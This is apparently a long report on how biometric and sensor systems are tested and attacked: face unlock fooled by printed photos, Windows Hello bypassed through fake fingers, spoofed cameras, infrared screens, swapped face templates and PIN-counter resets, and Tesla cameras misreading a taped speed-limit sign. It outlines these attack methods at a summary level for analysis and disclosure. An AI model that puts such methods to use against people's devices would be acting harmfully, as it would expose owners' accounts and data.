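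Phones using the two weaker classes of face unlock must also ask for the PIN, pattern or password more often. Motorola told Which? that its phones ask for a manual code after four idle hours and presented this as a built-in safety net. This does protect users, but Android requires it for any face unlock below Class 3.

According to Google, phone makers alone choose which class to aim for and are responsible for meeting its requirements. App developers decide whether to require Class 2 or Class 3. For *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, Axworthy asked British banks what face recognition they accepted. On Android, the Co-operative Bank accepted only Class 3 and Nationwide accepted Class 2 or 3. A dozen banks, including HSBC and Lloyds, allowed face recognition only on iPhones.

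Which? suspected that the phones it fooled in 2023 belonged in Class 1, the weakest class, but only Nokia confirmed this. Some of them might not qualify even for Class 1, because a photo that works easily and repeatedly may well succeed more than 30% of the time, the current limit for simple fakes in that class. Without the number of attempts for each phone, nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether the maker met Google's conditions.

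Which? also compared the phones with a voluntary standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It wrote that, under this standard, nobody should be able to fool two-dimensional face recognition more than once in 50,000 attempts. Which? seems to have confused this with the false acceptance rate, for which Android sets the same limit. A laboratory would need well over 100,000 consecutive failed attempts with photos to show that a fake succeeds so rarely. The photo results are bad even against the much looser limits for fakes.

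### A phone that fails and stays on sale

The Fairphone 6 failed both associations' photo tests. Fairphone told Which? that the phone's face unlock is a Class 1 system and that Android therefore blocks it from financial apps. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* covered the same test in April 2026.

A thief who steals this phone while it is locked but switched on can open the home screen by holding up a printed photo of its owner from social media. If the thief then opens a banking app that uses Android's biometric check, the photo will not work, because Android does not offer Class 1 face unlock to the app. The app asks for a fingerprint or a PIN instead. In a shop, Google Wallet requires Class 3 for larger payments. In Britain in 2023, it allowed a limited number of contactless payments of up to £45 without unlocking the phone.

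For payments, the restriction works and Fairphone's reply is accurate. The class system prevents the weak face unlock from approving the transactions that would do the most direct damage. The phone can legally be sold because no rule that Which? or Consumentenbond cites requires face unlock to resist a photo.

Even if payments are protected, a thief who has unlocked the phone can probably read the owner's email and use it to reset passwords for other services. Text messages may contain security codes, and the photo gallery may hold pictures of a passport. Google Wallet shows recent purchases and the last four digits of bank cards, which could help the thief answer a bank's security questions. Android's classes limit what face unlock itself may approve, but not what someone can do with an unlocked phone. A buyer who hears only that payments are safe could easily underestimate these risks.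 Fairphone told Which? that it was reviewing the wording of its warnings.

### ISO/IEC 30107-3 and certified laboratories

A laboratory that wants to report more than "fooled" or "not fooled" can use ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing and reporting presentation attack detection. The standard separates two errors. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector takes for real people, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people that it takes for fakes. For one kind of fake,

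$$APCER = \frac{\text{fakes classified as genuine}}{\text{fakes presented}}, \qquad BPCER = \frac{\text{genuine faces classified as fakes}}{\text{genuine faces presented}}.$$

Both measures are necessary because a detector that rejected everybody would have a perfect APCER but be useless. A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), covers the whole system. It counts a fake as successful only if it gets past the liveness check and matches the enrolled person. Of the three measures, it is the closest to Android's spoof acceptance rate.

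The laboratory must report APCER separately for each kind of fake. If 3 of 300 printed photos pass and 40 of 100 silicone masks pass, the combined error rate is about 11%, which would look tolerable on a data sheet. The separate rates are 1% for photos and 40% for masks.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves the pass mark to whoever runs the certification scheme. When a vendor advertises "ISO 30107-3 compliance", it means that a laboratory tested the product and reported the results in the prescribed way. Customers still need to know which fakes the laboratory used, how much time it had and how many fakes got through. Accreditation applies to the laboratory, and means that an outside body has checked that it is competent and that its methods are sound. *Biometric Test Center*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes a centre that is still validating its test methods and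 does not yet offer accredited tests.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, began certifying biometric components in 2018, using accredited laboratories that the vendor pays. To pass under the first version of its requirements, a system could accept no more than one in 10,000 attempts by random strangers, refuse no more than 3% of genuine attempts, and accept no more than 20% of attempts with any one kind of fake. FIDO has since revised the programme. A phone that a photo could unlock most of the time would have failed even the original version, but certification is voluntary, and a maker that calls its face unlock a mere convenience has little reason to pay for it.

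### Government tests and injected video

In September 2023 NIST published tests of the liveness software itself, covering 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine kinds of presentation attack. The algorithms worked from ordinary images, without a depth sensor and without asking the person to blink or turn their head. Some developers' algorithms caught two or three kinds of attack well, and none caught all nine. This supports reporting results separately for each kind of fake. A buyer cannot infer from the recent Pixels' success against a printed photo how they would fare against a mask. However, the developers chose to enter, and their algorithms were not necessarily those in phones on sale, so the results cannot replace a test of a particular handset.

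Photo tests of phones also reveal little about the face checks that banks use to open accounts remotely. Biometric Update's *Native smartphone face biometrics can be spoofed; UK consumer groups freaks out* points out that such checks usually run on a server, with their own liveness detection. In 2023 NatWest and Royal Bank of Scotland told Axworthy that their face checks went beyond the phone's biometrics in this way. A criminal attacking one of these systems may inject a deepfake instead of holding up a photo.

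ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover that attack, but the European specification CEN/TS 18099, from November 2024, does. It distinguishes the method of injection, such as a virtual camera (software that poses as a real one), from the content injected, such as a deepfake. The distinction matters because a system might detect a crude deepfake but not the virtual camera, and a better deepfake would then get in by the same route. ISO and IEC have been working on an international standard for the same problem. In its 2025 guidelines on digital identity, NIST already tells services that verify people remotely to check that the video comes from a genuine sensor.

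## Windows Hello and fingerprint readers under repeated attack, 2020 to 2026

Windows Hello is Microsoft's system for signing in to a computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN instead of a password. Between 2020 and 2025, five teams published the results of attacks on it. The first team failed on every Windows computer it tried. The other four succeeded, each against a different part of the system or with a different kind of access, which shows that one failed attack does not prove a system will resist others.

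### Fake fingers

In 2020 Talos, Cisco's security research group, tested whether someone with a home 3D printer could copy a fingerprint well enough to unlock phones and laptops. Rascagneres and Ventura, who described the work in *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing*, deliberately kept the budget low, assuming that a government agency could do anything they could do cheaply.

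The two researchers considered three ways of getting the print. An attacker could take a mould from the finger of an unconscious or drunk victim, a border officer could record the print with a fingerprint reader, and a thief could photograph it on a glass. The last two methods required a 3D-printed mould, which took most of the effort. A mould half a millimetre too large or too small was useless, and the resin shrank by varying amounts as it hardened. They made more than 50 moulds over several months and concluded that nobody using their methods and budget could copy a fingerprint quickly on demand.

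The fake fingerprints opened a padlock, a MacBook Pro and most of the phones. They never opened any of five Windows 10 laptops, two encrypted USB drives or a Samsung A70 phone. As a control, Rascagneres and Ventura tested the MacBook with the same fake that had failed on Windows. It worked 95% of the time, so a bad copy does not explain the Windows failures.

The testers' explanation for the laptop results was that Windows, not the sensor, compared the prints, so all five laptops used the same algorithm. If so, the five results are closer to one test repeated five times than to five separate tests. The A70's resistance is even less informative, because the phone also rejected real fingers far more often than the other devices.

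### What "80 percent" counts

Talos's summary gives an average success rate of about 80%, which refers to attempts, not the share of devices opened. Rascagneres and Ventura made 20 attempts on each device with their best fake and calculated the percentage that succeeded. They then averaged only the sensors that a fake had fooled at least once, which leaves out the Windows laptops, the USB drives and the A70. If a fake worked in 16 of 20 attempts on each of six devices and never worked on four others, Talos's method would give 80%, while the average over all ten devices would be 48%.

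The 80% is also a rate per attempt, and most devices allow several attempts. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A fake that works 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of opening a device within five tries. One that works only about 28% of the time still has an 80% chance within five tries, and one that works about 3% of the time has the same chance within 50.

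Talos found both limits on phones it tested. Apple's phone allowed five attempts, as Face ID does. Samsung's made the user wait 30 seconds after five failures but allowed ten such rounds, or 50 attempts in all, which Rascagneres and Ventura thought far too many. They tried more than 70 times on an Honor phone without reaching a limit, and found no limit on the padlock.

As with masks, real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula overstates what an attacker gains by pressing the same bad fake against the sensor again. It is more accurate for an attacker who can adjust the fake, or its position, between attempts. Rascagneres and Ventura considered a limit on attempts the best defence available to manufacturers. Such a limit also works against masks and photos.

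### What 20 failures leave open

The same formula shows how much the Windows result can rule out. The highest success rate still compatible with 20 straight failures, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05,$$

which is about 14%. If the true rate were any higher, 20 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval applied earlier to the mask videos would put it at about 17%.)

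A fake that succeeded on 14% of attempts would open a laptop within five tries about 53% of the time. Talos's 20 failures on a given laptop therefore cannot rule out a fake that would succeed more often than not before an Apple-style limit stopped it. Pooling the five laptops gives 100 failures and lowers the ceiling on the success rate to about 3%, but this treats the attempts as independent, which they may not be because the laptops shared an algorithm.

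More attempts would have narrowed this range but left a larger uncertainty about other attacks. Even after 10,000 failures, testers could conclude only that this kind of glue finger rarely works when pressed against the sensor. Rascagneres and Ventura warned that the devices they could not open were not necessarily safer, and estimated that a larger team with more money could open them. The next team attacked the connection between the sensor and the computer, so it didn't need a better fake finger.

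### Impersonating the sensor

CyberArk, an identity security company, examined face recognition in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2021). The work started from the fact that Windows decides based on whatever the camera sends. Windows Hello accepted external USB cameras. A USB device identifies itself to the computer, and the USB standard gives the computer no way to verify that identification.

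Tsarfati's team carried out an injection attack with a device that identified itself as a suitable camera and sent a stored infrared image of the enrolled person. The device also had to send colour pictures, which in one experiment were of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Windows still unlocked, which showed that it checked only the infrared images.

An attacker would need the victim's computer and an infrared picture of the victim's face. Tsarfati suggested hiding an infrared camera in a lift. He thought that someone might also convert an ordinary colour photo to infrared, though he had not done so. He knew of no criminal use, and Microsoft's *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021) recorded no attacks and rated exploitation "less likely".

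Under coordinated disclosure, CyberArk reported the fault to Microsoft on 23 March 2021, and Microsoft released a patch on 13 July, 16 weeks later. According to Microsoft's *KB5005478* (2021), the patch allowed only trusted cameras to be used for face sign-in, and an optional setting blocked external cameras. In August, CyberArk judged that an attacker could still succeed by copying an external camera that the computer already trusted. The patch still made the attack harder, because an attacker could previously imitate any camera. People who sign in through an external camera can remove the risk only by turning on the optional block, which also stops them from using that camera for face sign-in.

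In 2023 the security firm Blackwing Intelligence attacked the same connection on fingerprint readers, this time at Microsoft's request. Hackaday's *Easily Bypass Laptop Fingerprint Sensors and Windows Hello* (2023) reports that the request came from MORSE, a Microsoft team that stages attacks to find weaknesses. Blackwing had three months, so it chose three laptops with the most widely used built-in sensors: a Dell Inspiron 15, a Lenovo ThinkPad T14 and a Microsoft Surface Pro with a fingerprint reader in its keyboard cover. Blackwing got past the fingerprint check on all three.

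gHacks' *Security researchers bypass Windows Hello fingerprint authentication* explains that all three sensors were match-on-chip, meaning they compare fingerprints inside the sensor itself. The Windows algorithm that Talos held responsible for its failures therefore did not make the decision on these laptops. Matching on the chip keeps the stored prints away from the operating system, but the computer receives only the result and must verify that it came from the real sensor.

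Microsoft had designed the Secure Device Connection Protocol to guard against this. Blackwing found it switched off on the ThinkPad and on Microsoft's own Surface. The Dell used it, but MITRE's *CVE-2023-50430* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of security faults, records that the Dell's reader did not follow the protocol when someone enrolled a finger through Linux rather than Windows. An attacker could use this to get their own fingerprint accepted as the owner's.

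Each attack required physical access to a laptop whose owner had already set up fingerprint sign-in. Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs* adds that the sensors read fingerprints well but communicated insecurely with the computer. Jesse D'Aguanno, Blackwing's chief executive, told Dark Reading that the three sensor makers had since patched their chips, but neither he nor the publication could confirm it.

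Blackwing succeeded on all three laptops it tested, but three is too few to estimate what share of all laptops had the fault. It chose common sensors, though, so its findings probably applied to many other models. The test also found that manufacturers were shipping laptops without turning the protocol on, which a review of the protocol's design would have missed. Microsoft deserves some credit for commissioning the test and for the results becoming public, since one of the three laptops that failed was its own.

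### An infrared screen

Tsarfati's 2021 conference slides for *Bypassing Windows Hello for Business and Pleasure* end with ideas for further research, including converting colour images to infrared and manipulating the database of stored faces. Other teams had done both by 2025.

The first was a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Makers of infrared face recognition had long relied on ordinary screens not displaying infrared images, so that a video on a phone or tablet could not fool the camera. *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) showed how to modify an ordinary liquid crystal display to show infrared images for less than $400. The group played infrared recordings of faces to genuine Windows Hello cameras. This was a presentation attack, so a rule that only trusted cameras may connect would not have stopped it.

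They tested 22 volunteers on camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo, and the recordings fooled the system for every volunteer. If the volunteers are a fair sample, 22 successes in 22 people are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 87%, using the reverse of the calculation for Talos's zero. This is far stronger evidence than Bkav's mask videos.

The group also trained a generative model to turn colour footage into infrared video, and the resulting videos succeeded 97.93% of the time. This brings the attack closer to what a thief could manage, because colour footage of most people is easy to find. But the model still needed at least one matched pair of infrared and colour images of the victim, so a photo from social media would not have been enough.

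The attack failed when Hu and colleagues turned on a Windows setting called enhanced anti-spoofing, which makes the system check the colour camera as well. They ran their successful tests with the setting off, which was the default. The setting makes sign-in slower and less reliable in dim light, and users have to open any shutter covering the colour camera.

Microsoft introduced this setting after an even simpler attack. *Windows Hello for Business*, a survey of past attacks by the German security firm ERNW, describes how researchers at SySS, another German firm, fooled the system with a paper printout in 2017. The defence that stopped the modified screen was therefore already available, but most users would have had to find it and turn it on. Microsoft confirmed the new attack and released a patch in April 2025.

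A reasonable explanation for leaving the setting off is that Microsoft faced the usual trade-off between rejecting fakes and rejecting owners, and chose a default that favoured owners. In *Expand passwordless access with confidence* (2026), published that November, Microsoft wrote that users had reported face sign-in in low light as a common failure. It added an option that brightens the screen so that the camera can see the user. A defence that depends on good colour images would have made this complaint more frequent.

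### Changing the stored faces

ERNW itself did the other piece of research on Tsarfati's list. Its researchers, Baptiste David and Tillmann Oßwald, assumed a much more powerful attacker than the earlier teams had, one who already has administrator rights on the computer and wants to sign in as somebody else.

Windows encrypts its database of face templates, but everything needed to decrypt it is on the same computer, so an administrator can read and change the templates. In the demonstration that ERNW sent to Microsoft, a local administrator and an employee with a company network account had both enrolled on one machine. ERNW swapped the labels that tied their templates to their accounts, and each person's face then opened the other's account.

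David and Oßwald showed a variant in August 2025 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, one of them enrolled his face on a separate laptop, extracted the template and put it into his colleague's machine. He then logged in to the colleague's network account on that machine.

The templates are vulnerable because their encryption uses no secret from outside the computer. A PIN supplies such a secret, because only the user knows it. ERNW concluded that the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects cryptographic keys, would help little, because Windows must be able to read the templates before the user provides any secret, and an administrator could do the same. A complete repair would derive the key from the face itself, but this would require a massive redesign that ERNW did not expect Microsoft to attempt.

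Microsoft acknowledged the research but told Forbes that an attacker needed "prior administrative access to a target system". This is a strong reply for a laptop with one owner, since an administrator can already do almost anything on it. It is weaker for a company, where a technician may administer a shared computer without having any right to a colleague's network account. ERNW's method lets that technician get into the colleague's account.

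Microsoft has repaired other faults that only a privileged attacker can exploit. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-27906* (2026) describes a Windows Hello bypass that required high privileges, which Microsoft fixed in April 2026. The cost of a redesign therefore probably explains the unrepaired database better than the need for administrator rights does. Ordinary faults have also continued to appear. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53139* (2025) records one, patched in October 2025, in which Windows Hello transmitted sensitive information unencrypted.

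### A test the German state paid for

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), whose job is to assess IT products and recommend how to use them safely, provided most of ERNW's funding for this work. It is part of a series called "Windows dissected", which began in 2024 according to slides by David and Oßwald (2025). ERNW had earlier analysed Windows 10 for BSI in a project described on the agency's *SiSyPHuS Win10* page.

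The BSI published the full 170-page report on Windows Hello for Business, the company version of the system, in July 2026. ERNW notes that the annex describes internal interfaces that Microsoft had not documented. ERNW had reconstructed these by reverse engineering, working out how the software functions from the finished product. Other researchers can now start from this description instead of repeating the work.

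The report also covers tests at the camera, summarised in Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics*. The researchers enrolled a mask in place of a real face and then signed in with a different mask of the same person. The system can therefore mistake a mask for a living person at both enrolment and sign-in. This would not help a thief with a stolen laptop, because the owner would have enrolled a real face.

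In another test, someone enrolled while wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and a second person wearing the same things managed to sign in. When the first person enrolled again with their face uncovered, the researchers could no longer reproduce the error. An employer can prevent this fault by supervising enrolment to make sure faces are uncovered.

In a press text reprinted by ap Verlag as *Projekt »Windows seziert«: BSI veröffentlicht Sicherheitsanalysen von Windows Hello for Business*, the BSI recommends encrypting the disk and enrolling only one person on each device, which reduces the risk of one user taking over another's identity. It also recommends a TPM with protection against repeated guessing, and a Windows feature called Enhanced Sign-in Security. Belfiore (2026), in *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello*, reports the finding that a long PIN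 can be safer than biometrics on a computer without that feature. This agrees with ERNW's explanation, because the PIN adds a secret that the computer does not hold.

The work was publicly funded, and the BSI sells neither phones nor face recognition, so there was no conflict of interest like the one that cast doubt on the mask tests by Bkav and Kneron. However, the full report did not come out until eleven months after the Black Hat talk, and it examined an outdated 2021 edition of Windows 10. The project makes recommendations, and Microsoft decides whether to change the design.

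### The limits of Enhanced Sign-in Security

Microsoft offered Enhanced Sign-in Security as protection against both CyberArk's false camera and ERNW's altered templates. The feature moves sensitive biometric processing into memory isolated from the rest of Windows, where even an administrator should not be able to change it. It also requires a compatible sensor, to protect the data on the way to that memory.

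Enhanced Sign-in Security addresses the right weaknesses, but many people cannot simply turn it on. Microsoft's 2021 notice explains that it depends on special hardware, drivers and firmware that the manufacturer installs in the factory. Even a computer with all the right parts is exposed if the feature is off. CyberArk, responding to the patch, similarly objected that the protection works only for people who own particular cameras. Huculak (2026), in *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security?*, reports that Microsoft has since extended the feature to external fingerprint readers.

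Enhanced Sign-in Security and enhanced anti-spoofing are separate settings. Enhanced Sign-in Security protects biometric data from tampering, whereas Hu and colleagues presented a false face to a genuine camera without altering the data. A company that wants to defend against both attacks should check both settings.

### Guessing the PIN

When a face or fingerprint fails, Windows falls back on the PIN. In November 2026, Microsoft announced that users will have to enter their PIN after every restart before they can use face or fingerprint recognition. Nine days later, WinFuture's *TU Berlin* (2026) reported that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin had found a way round the limit on PIN attempts.

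Windows normally makes users wait longer after wrong PINs. The Berlin researchers placed their own hardware between chips in the computer and used faults in the TPM's protection to reset the counter that enforces the wait. They needed physical access and some time, but the equipment was fairly cheap. They tested four computers with AMD processors and five with Intel processors, and averaged 4.14 guesses a minute on AMD and 34.1 on Intel.

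WinFuture gives 40 hours to find a four-digit PIN, down from 69 days, and 20 days for a six-digit PIN, down from 19 years. The normal times correspond to one guess every ten minutes. The two shortened times seem to come from different processors, since 40 hours matches the AMD speed and 20 days matches the Intel speed. Dividing the number of possible PINs by each speed fills in the other two cases:

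| Time to try every PIN | Normal limit | Attack on AMD | Attack on Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| Six digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |

An attacker never needs to try the same PIN twice, so the formula for fake fingers does not apply here. If the owner chose the PIN at random, the chance of success rises in proportion to the number of PINs tried and reaches 50% after half of them. On average, a thief would therefore need about half the time listed in the table.

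AMD promised firmware updates between November 2026 and February 2027, though computer makers must pass them on to users. Intel said that the suppliers of the affected memory chips should fix the problem. According to the university, Microsoft planned to recommend six-digit PINs. These take a hundred times longer to search, but an attacker could still find an Intel laptop's PIN in at most about three weeks. A thief who wants the laptop's data may well be willing to wait that long.

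## A taped speed-limit sign and a car camera, 2018 to 2020

Every attack on Windows Hello required access to the victim's computer, but someone attacking a car that reads road signs needs access only to a sign. Researchers at the security company McAfee spent 18 months, ending in 2019, studying such attacks. They tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read speed limits with a camera from the Israeli supplier Mobileye that used the EyeQ3 chip.

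This was an uninvited test. McAfee's team worked on cars that colleagues made available and could not see the software inside the camera.

### From a webcam to a real car

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that the team began by repeating published attacks on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In a 2017 experiment that Claims Journal (2020) describes, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a computer vision system misclassify it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. McAfee's own stickers made a classifier connected to a webcam label a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign.

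The earlier stop-sign stickers had fooled a classifier, which is only one part of a self-driving car, but MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* and CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* both wrote that they had fooled a self-driving car. McAfee's team was clearer and admitted that tricking a webcam was not very special. It also noted that cars did not yet brake automatically for stop signs, so it switched to speed-limit signs, which some cars did act on.

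The team knew exactly how its own classifier worked, so it could design stickers to fool it. It expected the same stickers to fool Mobileye's closed system if both relied on similar image features. The stickers fooled Mobileye's system almost immediately, and the Tesla's display showed 85 mph for a 35 mph sign. The team then removed stickers one by one to see when the attack would stop working. The camera still misread the sign with only a strip of black electrical tape left, about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3.

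Anyone who had tested only the laboratory classifier would therefore have overestimated how hard the camera was to fool. Confusing the classifier took four stickers in the only positions that worked, and it read signs correctly when the team covered part of them or put stickers in random places. The final attack needed no knowledge of machine learning, and someone with a roll of tape could have found it by trial and error.

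### Acceleration under cruise control

McAfee's team learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that the car's cruise control could take its target speed from the sign reading, so a misread sign could change the car's speed as well as the number on its display. *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes the demonstration. The car rolls slowly towards the taped sign, and "85" appears on the instrument display. The driver then switches on the cruise control and the car accelerates hard.

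The driver braked at about 50 mph, according to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020). The cruise control's target speed was 50 mph above the limit, but the car never reached that speed, so MIT Technology Review's headline overstates what happened.

McAfee published a table of its test runs, which neither Bkav nor Kneron did for their masks. The Register reported that the team tested a Model X 125 times over four days with different arrangements of stickers. It tried the single strip of tape 43 times, and the camera read the sign as 85 in 25 of those tests, or 58%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 42% to 73%. A McAfee spokesperson said that once the camera had misread the sign, the cruise control set the wrong target speed every time.

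The 58% is the rate for the camera and not the chance of a speeding car. If $M$ means that the camera misreads the sign, $E$ that the driver then tells the cruise control to adopt the displayed limit, and $N$ that the driver fails to correct the speed, then

$$P(\text{speeding}) = P(M)\times P(E\mid M)\times P(N\mid M,E).$$

McAfee measured only the first factor. The driver had to double-tap the cruise control lever after the misreading, and most drivers passing a sign would have no reason to do so then. If one in 20 did, and one in ten of those failed to react to the acceleration (both invented figures), the chance per passing car would be about 0.3%. Finding the real figures would require a study of ordinary drivers.

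McAfee's team could not explain why the steps had to come in that order. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of advanced threat research, blamed the closed system, according to FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding*. Tesla's engineers could presumably have found the reason in their own code, and a commissioned test might have given McAfee the same access.

### How serious was it?

In a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, McAfee said the fault was not a serious risk to motorists. Povolny thought it "quite improbable" that attackers would try this before cars were truly autonomous. Stumpf added that the cruise control responds mainly to the vehicle in front, so the tape could not make a Tesla ram stopped traffic.

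Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, told CBS News that the study showed how dangerous Tesla's driver assistance could be for everyone on the road. McAfee's results don't support a claim that strong, because a driver had to act before the car sped up and could brake afterwards. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, argued that an attacker needs no access to the car, which is a better reason for concern. A strip of tape can affect every vulnerable car that passes until someone removes it, whereas a thief with a mask has to steal each phone.

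Mobileye told Gizmodo that it did not consider this an adversarial attack, because stickers on a sign "can confuse a human eye" too. It also said that the camera was meant to support a human driver, and that autonomous cars would check the camera's readings against other data, such as maps.

Neither McAfee nor Mobileye appears to have tested whether people would misread the sign. McAfee wrote that many people who saw it did not notice any alteration, but that does not show what number they read. Briefly showing the sign to a few dozen drivers and asking them would have settled the question easily. Even if some of them read 85, Mobileye's objection would be weak, because a person who sees "85" on a suburban street has good reason to doubt it, while the Tesla accepted the number without checking whether it was plausible.

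Mobileye's argument about the camera's purpose was stronger. It had built the camera to assist a driver, and Tesla used the camera's readings to control the car's speed. A misread speed limit may be tolerable on a display, and cruise control that follows the limit is sensible if the limit is right. The danger came from combining the two, so testing either part separately could have missed it.

### Disclosure without a repair

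McAfee reported its findings to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October, and published them on 19 February 2020. Tesla had 145 days' notice, more than the 90 days that McAfee cites. Both companies thanked McAfee, but neither stated any plan to repair the existing platform. However, MIT Technology Review reports that Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Tesla did not answer reporters' questions, so its reasons are unknown.

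Coordinated disclosure works best when the vendor can fix the product remotely and expects publication to embarrass it. Microsoft patched the flaw behind CyberArk's camera attack within 16 weeks. McAfee had much less leverage because Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016 and, according to Povolny, the old cars could not be upgraded to the newer hardware.

That explains why Tesla did not replace the cameras, but a repair might not have required new ones. Tesla had described the link between sign reading and cruise control in the notes for a software release, so it could perhaps have changed the link in a later one. For example, the car could have asked the driver to confirm any limit far above its current speed. Outsiders can't easily tell how much work this would have taken on such old hardware.

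Stumpf estimates that around 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable camera, though some may no longer have been on the road. Audi, Mazda, Nissan and others also used the EyeQ3, and he puts the possible total at up to 5.7 million vehicles. The Register's figure of over 40 million seems to be a mistake, because McAfee gives that number for Mobileye's cameras in general. Nobody appeared to have tried the tape on the other brands. Their cameras might misread the sign too, but this would only display the wrong speed limit unless the car also used that number to set its speed.

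McAfee published its findings despite the legal risk that uninvited testers can face, but it could not make anyone repair a car. Owners who hear of the fault can still check the displayed limit before double-tapping the lever, and McAfee needed nobody's approval to tell them so. Testers could also have tried the same tape on an Audi and a Nissan, much as the consumer associations test every phone with the same kind of photo. This seems the most useful of the experiments that nobody did, because it would have shown whether the fault was confined to one ageing fleet.

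Testers can also influence the next product. McAfee got access to a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not fool the camera. Mobileye said its newer versions dealt with such cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because McAfee called its testing "very limited" and did not report the number of attempts in its post. Even if the tape had failed ten times in a row, that would be compatible with a success rate of about 26%, by the calculation applied earlier to Talos's fake fingers. The tape did not affect the newest Teslas either, but apparently only because they did not read speed-limit signs at all.

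Leaving a low-risk fault in a shrinking number of old cars may well have been reasonable, but the companies that would have paid for the repair made that decision and gave the owners no public explanation.

### Why published attacks often fail on real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) came out seven months before McAfee's report and claims the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system. Its researchers printed speed-limit signs with alterations meant to be hard for people to notice, and report that the signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving. These two successes don't show that the many sign attacks in academic papers would work on cars in general.

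The first large-scale measurement of attacks on sign recognition in commercial cars, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, found that they mostly do not work. Earlier papers had generally tested attacks on academic models, so the researchers tried existing attacks physically on the sign-reading systems of cars on the market. Some attacks were designed to hide a real sign and others to make the car see a false one. Against certain functions of certain systems, an attack worked 100% of the time, but that success did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rates were much lower than the earlier papers had led people to expect.

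One likely reason is what the researchers call spatial memorisation. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, instead of judging each camera image afresh. Suppose that a car takes $n$ independent looks at a sign as it approaches, that an attack fools each look with probability $q$, and that a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attack that hides a real sign must work on every look, while a fake sign has to work only once:

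$$P(\text{hide}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If the car's camera looks at a sign 20 times, an attack that hides the sign on 90% of looks succeeds against the car about 12% of the time, because it has to work on every look. A fake sign that fools the camera on 10% of looks succeeds about 88% of the time, because it has to work only once. Scoring both attacks image by image would rank the hiding attack higher, even though it is less likely to succeed against the car.

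Real products are more complicated. Successive images of the same sign are very similar, so the looks are not independent. A car may also wait for several matching detections before it accepts a sign, which would make it harder to fool with a fake. McAfee's tape fits neither formula exactly because it changed the number on a genuine sign, so the result would depend on whether the car kept its first reading or its latest one.

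*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fake-sign attack called DiffSign, which the researchers tested on vehicles from two leading brands. They drove past each fake ten times, and the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist. The overall success rate was 97%, which would fit 29 successes in 30 runs. That is high for real products, but the test covered only two systems on one sunny afternoon, so it does not overturn the finding that success on one car is weak evidence of success on another.

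The DiffSign team moved the car away after every run to clear its memory of the sign. Otherwise the car might have displayed what it remembered from the previous run, and one success could have been counted several times. If the 2016 Teslas had a similar memory and McAfee took no such precaution, McAfee's 43 runs were not fully independent, and the range of uncertainty is wider than 42% to 73%.

### Testing the whole car

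Laboratory tests can understate or overstate how vulnerable a car is. McAfee's classifier resisted changes that fooled the Mobileye camera, while many academic attacks beat research models and then failed on cars. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume a vehicle is safe because its neural network scores well, and researchers should not claim that cars are vulnerable just because they have fooled a network.

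Even a test on a real car may not show whether an attack changes how the car drives. The DiffSign team counted a run as successful if the false sign appeared on the display, which shows that the sign-reading system failed but not that the car would change speed. McAfee tested whether the error made the car speed up and found that it did so only after a particular action by the driver. This test required a suitable Tesla, a driver willing to brake in time and a safe place to do it, all of which are harder to arrange than another run on a webcam.

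## Evolv's weapons scanners and the test report its maker edited

McAfee's team could test a Tesla without Tesla's permission because anyone can buy or borrow a car. Weapons scanners are harder to get. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, typically charges tens of thousands of dollars a year for one, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that Evolv refused to let IPVM, a security equipment research firm, test its main product, the Evolv Express. Much of what the public knows about how well the Express finds weapons therefore comes from a single 2021 test that Evolv agreed to, paid for and helped write up.

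### What the Express does

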